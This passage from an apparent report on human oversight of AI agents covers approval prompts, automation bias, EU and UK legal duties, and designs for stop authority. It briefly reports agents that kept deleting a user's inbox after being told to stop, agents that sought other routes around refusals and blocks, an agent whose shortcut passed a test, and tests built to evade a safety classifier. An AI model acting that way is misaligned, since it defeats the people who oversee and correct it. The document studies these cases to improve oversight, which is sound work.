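Of the survey's respondents, 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. That would be a sensible use of limited attention, but it depends on reading every request at least briefly to see what it asks for. Someone who has approved the last 50 without reading them may not notice that the next one asks to delete something. This could explain how people can sincerely report checking dangerous requests while testers approved 86% of them. The two groups also differed, since the survey's respondents were volunteers describing their own projects, some of them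 recruited from online communities about AI agents.

### Harm in real sessions

Experiments with harmless prompts can't show how much damage people's approvals lead to, so Anthropic examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those that used the classifier.

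These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so the comparison depends on how often each kind gets flagged. If the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 classifier sessions, serious unrequested harm would occur in about six manual sessions and seven classifier sessions out of every 10,000 of each. The classifier's apparent advantage would then disappear. Sessions that run longer without interruption may well give the safety systems more to flag.

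Users also chose which mode to work in. If they reserved manual approval for their riskiest projects, those sessions would contain more serious harm even if people reviewed commands well. The result is consistent with the experiment, but it is much weaker evidence that manual approval fails.

Users' accounts of lost files suggest that many had stopped reviewing actions before anything went wrong. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. They judged that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the agent acted under automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt gave the user too little information to make an informed decision; six involved both. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent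 could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

The reports don't show how often prompts prevent harm, because someone who refuses a harmful command has no loss to report. They also don't show how many people saw a clear warning sign and approved the command anyway, as most of Anthropic's testers did. But they do show that automatic approval can do lasting damage. Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user could recover, 40% involved at least some permanent loss.

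### Interrupting instead of approving

People can approve fewer of an agent's actions individually without paying less attention. In a study of Claude Code published in February 2026, Anthropic found that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions, according to the Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reposts Anthropic's text. A turn is one round of work in response to a user's message.

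Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which new users approve each step while experienced ones let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. The survey by Salerno and colleagues is consistent with this interpretation, as 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary. Supervising this way could be a better use of attention than answering every prompt, because a developer who follows the work as a whole may notice that the agent has misunderstood the task.

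However, experienced users may give the agent longer jobs. If their turns contain twice as many actions as new users' turns, they interrupt slightly less often per action at 9% of turns than new users do at 5%. Anthropic also acknowledges that people may simply be changing default settings they never liked. Users interrupt for many reasons, including to add information, so the interruption rate, like the rejection rate, doesn't measure the share of faults caught.

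People also have to be watching an agent to interrupt it, and the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed seldom were. They relied on signs such as an unusually long run to tell when something had gone wrong. This may work for an agent stuck in a loop, but a nine-second deletion gives no such sign. Some developers also found it hard to correct an agent partway through a job, and one preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

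Refusing one action does not stop an agent, because it may try another route to the same goal. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues saw this happen after several refusals. Telling the agent to stop may not work if the instruction is only a message to the model. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm with her before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and continued after she told it to stop.

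## What do laws and official guidance ask of the designated person?

A law can require an organisation to name someone, to give that person the power to stop a system, or to prove that the power works. The EU's AI Act mainly requires organisations to give someone the power to stop a system, while Britain's rules for senior managers in finance require firms to name someone. The requirement to prove that the power works is the least common, although some lawyers read the wording of the AI Act as including it.

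### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires providers of high-risk systems to design each system so that people can oversee it "effectively" while it is in use. The table lists what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, and the step towards an effective stop that each ability supports.

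| Ability | Step |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Noticing a problem |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Judging that the output is wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | Judging that the output is wrong |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Acting on that judgement |
| Interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state | Making the stop take effect |

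The "safe state" requirement addresses partial stops like Grigorev's first, which left work half-finished. The five abilities don't include having enough time, but a regulator could still argue that nobody can properly monitor a system that acts faster than they can read.

Article 14 adds a rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Two checkers don't always do better than one, but separate checks prevent the second person from relying on the first one's answer. If lawmakers consider the rule disproportionate, EU or national law can waive it in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can have very serious consequences.

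Article 26 sets out deployers' duties. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but they can decide how to organise the work and don't have to designate one person. If they have reason to think that a system may present a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the authorities. The legal duty to stop the system therefore falls on the organisation. The overseer must be able to stop it, but neither article obliges them personally to do so.

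These duties cover only high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or act as safety components in certain products. Moving a website with a coding agent, as Grigorev did, would probably not count. But under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose agent can count as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful without consistently excluding high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. The law firm Arthur Cox notes in its summary of the draft that involving a human does not change a system's classification.

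Automation bias could undermine an exemption in the EU's AI Act. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that providers can decide for themselves that a system in a listed area poses no significant risk. One permitted reason is that the system isn't meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. But reviewers may defer to a system meant only to support them, and if the provider claims the exemption, Article 14's safeguards against automation bias don't apply.

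### Which duties apply now

As of December 2026, neither article applies yet. The EU postponed both in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Duty | Original date | Current position |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of high-risk systems in listed areas, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
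| Oversight of high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Applies from 2 August 2028 |
| AI literacy of staff | 2 February 2025 | Applies now, in a weaker form |

Systems already on the market or in use before the new dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The July law also weakened the literacy duty, so organisations must now take measures that support their staff's AI literacy rather than ensure it.

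### When a human decision still counts as automated

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018 and covers automated decisions whether or not they involve AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's consent. An organisation can also avoid the restriction by involving a human in the decision, so the scope of Article 22 depends on what counts as involvement.

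Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A token gesture does not count, and signing insurance denials in batches, as former Cigna employees described, would be very unlikely to meet this standard.

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling to mean that a lender's decision can count as automated if it rests decisively on the score, even when the person responsible has real power to decide otherwise. They conclude that a company could comply with both oversight articles of the AI Act and still make an automated decision under the GDPR.

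This is the closest EU law comes to addressing whether people use their power. But a high rate of agreement with a score doesn't prove that the score was decisive, because a careful reviewer may reach the same answers independently.

### Rules that name someone, and rules for agents

Britain's Senior Managers regime, which began with banks in 2016, makes named individuals answerable for their areas of the business. The regulator must approve the people who hold certain senior roles, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise that manager, but only if it shows that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB Bank's former chief information officer £81,620 because he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised a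 supplier properly before a computer migration that went badly wrong.

A senior manager under the regime has more power than an employee appointed to watch a screen. They can usually hire staff, delay a launch or replace a supplier, so they control much of what determines whether anyone catches a fault. They answer for the steps they took as well as the outcome. But the regime is not specific to AI and doesn't require anyone to have a working stop button.

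The EU has a looser arrangement for companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities that these companies must allocate under the code: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people given these responsibilities must also get appropriate staff, money, information and computing power, which makes it harder to give someone the responsibility without the means to carry it out.

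Singapore's government published a voluntary framework for AI agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to allocate responsibility for an agent, limit what the agent can do, and require human approval at important checkpoints, such as before an irreversible action. It also recommends auditing whether human oversight remains effective, since reviewers are prone to automation bias and alert fatigue. Singapore therefore asks more directly than the EU for proof that oversight works, but a regulator cannot fine a company just for ignoring the framework.

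| | Named person? | Power to stop? | Proof that the power works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | No, but suitable people must have the task | Yes | Arguably, because oversight must be effective |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No | The reviewer must be able to change the decision | In part, because a court can examine what decided the outcome |
| Senior Managers regime | Yes | Not specifically | No, but managers must take reasonable steps |
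| Singapore's framework for agents | Allocated responsibilities | Yes, at checkpoints | Yes, but only as advice |

### The case against oversight duties

Ben Green made the best-known case against these rules in a 2022 paper. He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. An oversight rule can do harm by making a faulty system seem safe enough to use. An agency that might otherwise have had to abandon the system can answer critics by pointing to the official who reviews its output. When something goes wrong, that official takes the blame instead of the agency or the company that sold the system.

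Green would put the burden on the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and give evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then decide whether to approve the plan.

The experiments on automation bias strongly support the first part of Green's argument. It is harder to test whether oversight rules legitimise bad systems, because we can't observe which systems governments would have abandoned without the rules.

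The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS, shares several of these concerns. Its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) lists 12 mistaken assumptions, including that human oversight can make up for a defective system. The EDPS warns that organisations may test a system less thoroughly if they expect its operators to catch errors.

Another of the 12 is that operators have real authority to decide. They may fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that turns out to be right, or feel unqualified to challenge it. The EDPS gives the example of the algorithm that England's exams regulator used to set grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

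Formal authority didn't help much in Poland either. From 2014 to 2019, job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers could override the category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. These examples show how authority can fail, but they don't measure how often that happens. The European Data Protection Supervisor states that it is not offering a legal interpretation.

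With AI agents, the person in charge may also be unable to reconstruct what happened. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report by Passi and Singh (2026) for the research institute Data & Society, describes a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The messages contained 7,230 words and would take about half an hour to read.

Checking only the answer is quicker but can miss a fault. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory that was testing agents on data about fruit flies. One agent was supposed to average each fly's speed and then average across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. By luck, its result was close enough to pass the test, and the researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

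Passi and Singh argue that a person can intervene effectively only if they know the system's limits, can see what it is doing and can control it. Developers tend to add pause buttons and approval prompts instead, partly because these are easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. Because appointing a responsible person is not enough, Passi and Singh want organisations to specify who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials, inspect its records or order a rerun, and to give those people time for the task. Their evidence comes largely from one laboratory and does not show how many more faults people would catch under these conditions.

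### What a legal duty adds

Defenders of oversight duties can accept most of this criticism and still argue that a duty gives courts and regulators something to enforce. If a rule like Article 26 had covered the Polish job centres, managers who prohibited overrides would have denied advisers the authority the rule requires. Without such a rule, a regulator may have no grounds to object until the system breaks some other law.

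The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to meet separate requirements for accuracy and risk management, so human oversight doesn't replace a sound system. Article 14 is aimed especially at the risks that remain after those requirements are met. According to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), the European Commission's scientific and ethics advisers made a similar case in November 2026. They called for "meaningful human oversight" along with independent evaluation of models, and for stronger testing and safeguards for highly autonomous or hard-to-reverse uses.

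Laux and Ruschemeier think the duty could be demanding. They argue that, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, a provider must find out whether its measures against automation bias work, not just warn overseers about the bias in the manual. Once the duties apply, large companies that break them could face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

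Article 14 of the EU AI Act places the duty concerning automation bias on the provider, but the deployer controls many causes of that bias, such as workload and training. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the competence and support required by Article 26 should include help with automation bias, although Article 26 doesn't mention it. They also warn that a provider worried about fines might encourage overseers to reject too many of the system's outputs. The needless stops would harm the deployer and the people affected by its decisions.

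It is also unclear how a regulator would recognise effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a lack of clear standards for when oversight is effective or when overseers understand a system well enough. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards should refer to the latest research on how people work with AI, so that the requirement changes with the evidence. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, company teams asked to document their human oversight often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

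### Why automation bias is hard to prove

If a reviewer approves a wrong output and someone is harmed, a lawyer who wants to prove that automation bias was the cause has to show that the reviewer would have decided differently without the output. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that a single decision is rarely enough to show this, because psychologists detect the bias by comparing many decisions. Recreating a workplace as an experiment would usually cost too much.

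In the experiment with family doctors, the doctors' first diagnosis matched the AI assistant's error 55.8% of the time when its diagnoses were displayed and 38.8% when they were hidden. If we take these figures at face value, the display accounts for about 30% of the matching errors made when it was shown ((55.8 − 38.8) / 55.8). In any one case, the doctor would probably have made the same mistake without it. A court that asks whether the display probably caused the error would therefore have to answer no every time, even if the display had misled many doctors.

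It is easier to prove that an automated aid caused a mistake when people working without it would almost never make that mistake. In Skitka's experiment, the aid gave students wrong instructions for some events, and students without the aid handled nearly all of those events correctly. If an aided student followed one of the wrong instructions, the aid was almost certainly the cause. But few employers have a comparable group doing the same work without the system.

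Some decisions also have no agreed right answer to compare with the reviewer's. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider treats it as a sign of unfairness if the selection rate for women is below 80% of the rate for men. If the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%. An overseer may still reasonably judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't depend on the provider's threshold. Accepting the selection is therefore not clear evidence of automation bias.

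Laux and Ruschemeier consider expert testimony the most practical form of evidence. An expert could examine what the overseers were told about automation bias and check time stamps for signs of inattention. Time stamps can show that a reviewer had no time to open a file, but they are less informative about someone who spent a minute on the case, because they don't show what that person looked at. The logs may also have been deleted, since the AI Act generally requires deployers to keep them for only six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it.

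Regulators will probably find it easier to challenge how an organisation arranges oversight than to prove that automation bias affected a particular decision. Before anyone is harmed, they can ask whether reviewers have enough time, whether managers allow overrides and whether anyone has measured how often reviewers catch the system's errors. This helps less with compensation claims, because a person who has been harmed may still have to prove what caused the decision in their own case.

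## How should stop authority over fast AI agents be arranged?

A duty to oversee an AI agent leaves open which actions a person should review and what should happen to the rest. Two different answers appeared in the summer of 2026, both from people who accept that anyone who approves actions one after another soon stops reading them.

### Redesigning the work or replacing the reviewer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, want developers and employers to redesign the work around what a reviewer can take in. They argue that supervising an agent weakens the skills it requires, because someone who only approves code gets little practice at writing it and gets worse at spotting errors. They also warn of a feedback loop in which tired users approve anything that reads smoothly, and agents trained on those approvals learn to produce plans that are easy to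 approve. Their proposals include fewer and better-timed requests, breaks, planted errors, and an end to productivity targets that discourage careful review.

Amazon's security leadership would rely mainly on automated limits. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, compared human reviewers to nurses who respond to every alarm on their first day but miss a real emergency after weeks of false ones, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. Amazon bans certain destructive actions outright, caps each agent's permissions and generates narrower permissions for each task. Its logs identify each agent and the person it works for. Under what Brandwine calls "accountability end to end", the person who deployed an agent answers for any damage, even if they never approved the step that caused it.

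The two positions overlap a good deal. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend firm limits on what agents may do without approval, and automated checks for anything that doesn't need human judgement. Amazon still uses human reviewers. It added reviews by senior engineers after a series of incidents linked to AI-assisted changes, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Amazon said that only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools, and that it happened because an engineer followed wrong advice an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

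The main disagreement is over how much a person can contribute while the agent is working. For routine commands, the evidence favours Brandwine, since Anthropic's classifier caught far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. But those testers faced a stream of prompts, and nobody seems to have tested how well an engineer does with 25 decisions a day and several minutes for each, which is closer to what Mitchell and colleagues propose. Neither side has published a trial of its complete arrangement.

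### Measures tested on people working with AI

Asking people to make fewer, more important decisions should help them notice faults and judge them correctly, because they can spend more time on each decision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the major agent platforms are moving in this direction, with plan reviews and warnings about irreversible actions. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes another design, in which the agent must ask the user about any unresolved choice with serious consequences before it starts work that depends on the answer.

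Reducing the number of prompts isn't enough. In Yan's experiment, people who set their own rules in advance saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but they blocked about 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than people who were asked about every action. Most of their rules told the agent to ask, which only postponed the decision. Their 16 "never" rules blocked 31 actions without anyone paying attention at the time. An organisation may therefore gain more by banning what an agent never needs to do than by having the agent ask about it less often. Bans also depend on reliable software, and when Yan separately tested a program that sorts tools into categories, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that a ban should have covered.

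A clearer display saves reviewers time but may not help them catch more faults. The last of three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. Plans and summaries can also mislead reviewers. The Singapore document cites work by Google DeepMind researchers, who anticipate attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

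Another remedy is to have people judge before they see the system's answer. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this with 150 people, who read witness statements about three crimes and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. They also saw ratings from a supposed AI system, which was right about the first two defendants and wrong about the third. For the third defendant, 66.2% of the people who judged first gave the rating that the statements supported, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the wrong answer.

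The people who judged first then saw the AI's answer and could confirm or change their own. Only 43.2% of them were right at this stage, which was not reliably better than the 34.2% among people who saw the AI's answer before giving a view. By the published counts, just 25 of the 150 adopted the wrong answer outright, while 67 settled on "medium".

A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had much the same result. When the AI was wrong, people who judged first gave ratings 9 or 10 points closer to the correct end of a 100-point scale. After they saw the AI's answers, 31% of them were right in all three cases where it was wrong, compared with 30% of the other group.

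People make a better first judgement if they make it before seeing the system's output, but the benefit can disappear if they can then revise it. Agudo and colleagues suggest that someone else should resolve any disagreement. With an AI agent, an engineer could write down which systems a job should touch, and what it must not delete, before opening the agent's plan. If the plan differed, the software could hold it until a colleague had reviewed it. This takes time from two people, so it suits only a few decisions. The study's participants were laypeople judging guilt, and engineers may be better at sticking to a sound first judgement about their own systems.

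Automatic blocks make up for people who fail to notice a fault or can't act in time. Anthropic's version lets an agent read and search files freely, because these steps can't change anything, and sends riskier actions to a classifier. The classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending a company's secrets elsewhere. Anthropic explains that a user who wants to go ahead with such an action has to leave the automatic mode or run the command personally.

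Such checks still make mistakes. The testing company Apollo Research designed actions to get past the classifier, which missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Checks can also block an action wrongly, which stops work until someone lifts the block. The hospital trial of a near-compulsory stop ended early because the stop delayed treatment for four patients, so whoever is allowed to lift a block has to be easy to reach.

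As with a refusal, an agent may respond to a block by looking for another route. Brandwine describes agents that keep trying to delete and recreate a database after learning that they lack permission. He reports much better results from telling the agent why it must not do something, but gives no figures. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A person must then check the agent's actions through approval prompts, which people review badly, just when the agent is behaving oddly. A full halt, with a list of what the agent had tried, might work better, but nobody seems to have tested whether people lift such halts wisely.

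### Measures inferred from other fields

If the named person doesn't respond, the agent should normally wait, so that the person has time to act and silence doesn't count as approval. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a design in which a review pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and then resumes the work accordingly. The argument for waiting is based on comparing how fast agents act with how fast people can respond, since no experiment seems to have measured how much harm it prevents. Waiting delays the work, and a long queue of waiting agents puts pressure on the reviewer to approve quickly. Some jobs, such as moving a live database, are unsafe to pause halfway, so the agent should ask before it starts them.

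Protecting people from blame for needless stops affects whether they decide that stopping is worth it. In the earlier model, people act on weaker suspicions when a needless stop has milder consequences for them. Toyota's stop cord works on this principle. But protection may not be enough, since pilots expect support for a go-around and still land from nearly all unstable approaches. Mitchell and colleagues would go further and separate the reviewer's job from that of anyone who gains from an approval. However, an outsider may know less about the project and stop more work that was fine.

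The evidence for limiting how long people review is mixed. EU rules generally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray image review, followed by at least 10 minutes of rest or other work. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied screeners at work over four months. CASRA (2023), a security screening research institute, concluded from the results that 30 to 40 minutes seems feasible if screeners can stop early when their concentration fades. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* found that experts reading mammograms mostly performed better as they worked through a batch. One suggested reason is that they can look at each image for as long as they need. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* calls the research on how long to work without a break apparently contradictory.

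Limiting the number of decisions each person makes may therefore be more useful than limiting the length of their shift. The time-pressure experiments support giving each decision enough time, and Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts, though the group who got that far was not the same as the group who answered the earlier prompts. A limit costs money, because someone else has to make the remaining decisions or the agents have to do less.

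Drills test whether a person can act in time and whether the stop takes effect. Someone could tell the engineer, without warning, to halt an agent working on a copy of the live system. The organisation would then count the actions carried out after the order, check that no scheduled job restarted the work, and restore the data from a backup. Grigorev's first stop left duplicate resources behind, and a drill could have revealed this kind of problem before any real data was at risk. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, argues that rules should require a demonstrated ability to override a system, and that people should regularly practise the work without AI. Both measures take staff away from other work, and there is no direct evidence from AI agents for either.

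Planted test faults show how many faults a reviewer catches, and they make faults less rare. Many airports use software that adds stored images of guns, knives or bombs to X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screener reports them. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these images. At many airports, screeners whose detection rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

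The 88% may not apply to real weapons, because some of the planted images are easy to recognise as fakes. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate a sample of 600. The screeners judged 34% to contain a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for weapons among loose items in a tray and 8% for weapons in a bag. Someone who learns to spot the flaws will score well without getting better at finding weapons.

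For AI agents, the software could show the reviewer a faulty proposal that never runs, even if approved. The planted proposals would have to resemble the agent's real mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missing one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining for the reviewer. They acknowledge that recording reviewers' behaviour is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge their performance. Judging them this way could undermine the protection from blame, since people who fear a low score may refuse anything unusual.

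### What collision-avoidance commands and trading halts suggest

Aviation and finance already have automatic safeguards for emergencies that develop too fast for discussion. Airliners carry a system that tracks nearby aircraft and, when a collision may be less than a minute away, commands the pilots to climb or descend. On 1 July 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, a controller told the crew of a Russian airliner to descend. Their system commanded them to climb, but they kept descending. The crew of a cargo aircraft also descended, as their own system commanded, and the two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. International rules now require pilots to follow the system even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

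This rule takes away some of the pilots' discretion for good reasons. The two aircraft's systems coordinate their commands, and the controller may not know what those commands are. Following a false command usually means only a small change of height, whereas ignoring a correct one can kill everyone on board. Similarly, an unnecessary automatic halt on an AI agent does much less harm than ignoring a necessary one, if the agent can resume where it left off. The person in charge should then be free to stop the agent at any time, but not to dismiss an automatic halt with a single click. The argument is weaker if a halt would leave a job half-finished and unsafe.

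Stock exchanges use halts to give people time to think. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%, unless the fall comes late in the day. A 20% fall ends trading until the next day. These halts are automatic, so nobody has to notice the fall or take the blame for stopping the market. But badly chosen thresholds can make a fall worse. In January 2016 China introduced halts at 5% and 7%, which ended trading early on two days in the first week. Critics argued that the halts encouraged investors to sell before the next one, and the authorities suspended them after four trading days.

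An agent could be halted automatically when it deletes too many files in a minute or spends too much money in an hour, much as trading is halted when an index falls too far. These limits would catch a runaway process, but a single command can delete a whole database, so destructive commands need a separate block. Trading resumes automatically after a 15-minute halt, but an agent that did the same might continue with a destructive plan, which is a reason to require a person to restart it. *Get the foundation right* (Moore, 2026) reports that Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, said AI safety can't rely on an "emergency brake".

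With these safeguards in place, the named person would handle the slower decisions. They would set the agent's permissions, approve plans and irreversible steps, lift halts, and take the agent off work it does badly. These decisions depend on knowing what the organisation wants, which a person may understand better than the agent does. They also take minutes instead of seconds, so it is fairer to hold someone responsible for them. Amazon's rule that whoever deploys an agent answers for it makes sense if that person makes these decisions. If another team sets the permissions, that team should answer for them.

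### One engineer and 20 agents

Suppose a named engineer oversees 20 agents that together take 3,000 actions a day, and has six hours a day for review. The figures in this example are invented unless a source is given.

If the engineer had to approve all 3,000 actions, they would have 7.2 seconds for each, with no pauses. Alternatively, an automated check could screen every action while the engineer reviewed only 15 plans and 10 irreversible steps. At ten minutes per plan and six minutes per step, the engineer's reviews would take three and a half hours.

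The engineer would also have to deal with blocked actions. If the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of sound actions, the rate in Anthropic's earlier test, there would be about 12 needless blocks a day. With two correct blocks added, the 14 would take another 70 minutes at five minutes each, bringing the total to 4 hours and 40 minutes. The engineer could spend the remaining 80 minutes sampling finished work.

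Suppose that 50 actions in a month of 20 working days are harmful, and 10 of these are irreversible. The automated check blocks 80% of harmful actions, reversible and irreversible alike. The engineer catches 15% of harmful actions when approving everything, and 60% of the irreversible ones when reviewing them for six minutes each. The table shows how many harmful actions the agents would still carry out in a month.

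| Arrangement | Irreversible | Reversible |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer approves everything, with no automated check | 8.5 | 34 |
| Automated check, then engineer approves everything else | 1.7 | 6.8 |
| Automated check, then engineer reviews plans and irreversible steps | 0.8 | 8 |

The automated check prevents most of the harm. Moving the engineer to the more serious decisions then halves the irreversible harm but lets through about one more reversible mistake a month. This benefit depends on the engineer catching more faults when given more time. If the catch rate for irreversible steps stayed at 15%, this arrangement would let through 1.7 irreversible actions and 8 reversible ones, which is slightly worse than having the engineer approve everything the automated check allows.

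The calculation also assumes that the software recognises every irreversible step and that the engineer and the check miss things independently. Anthropic's testers and classifier tended to miss the same commands, so the engineer would probably add less than the table suggests. But the calculation leaves out any harm the engineer prevents by rejecting a bad plan.

Pausing by default would slow the agents down. The engineer would make 39 decisions a day, averaging about seven minutes each. If requests arrived at random and varied widely in length, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 25 minutes before the engineer started on a request. A deputy could shorten the wait and cover absences, as long as each request had one clearly named owner at any time. Without a deputy, anything that needed approval at night would wait until morning.

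Planting one fault a day would show whether the engineer's reviews were working. Only about two harmful irreversible steps a month would get past the automated check and reach the engineer, too few to measure a catch rate. With 20 planted faults a month, the engineer would see about 11 times as many faults. One month would give only a rough estimate. If the engineer caught 14 of the 20, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%. If the engineer kept catching 70% for six months, the range would narrow to between 61% and 77%.

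The organisation should record the following each month.

| What to record | What it helps to detect |
|---|---|
| Planted faults caught, by type | Faults that the engineer doesn't notice or misjudges |
| Sound proposals refused | Needless stops |
| Minutes per decision and decisions per day | Too little time to check |
| Average wait, and requests nobody answered | Too few reviewers |
| Automatic halts, and how many the engineer lifted wrongly | A badly set check or careless restarts |
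| Irreversible actions that ran without review | Gaps in the software's list of irreversible steps |
| Faults in a random sample of completed actions | Harm that both the check and the engineer missed |
| Actions carried out after the stop order in a drill | A stop that is slow or doesn't hold |
| Complaints or penalties after a needless stop | Pressure to let things through |

These records should go to a manager who can hire a deputy, reduce the number of agents or restrict their permissions. The engineer may be able to correct a careless habit, but can't make up for a workload that leaves seven seconds per action.
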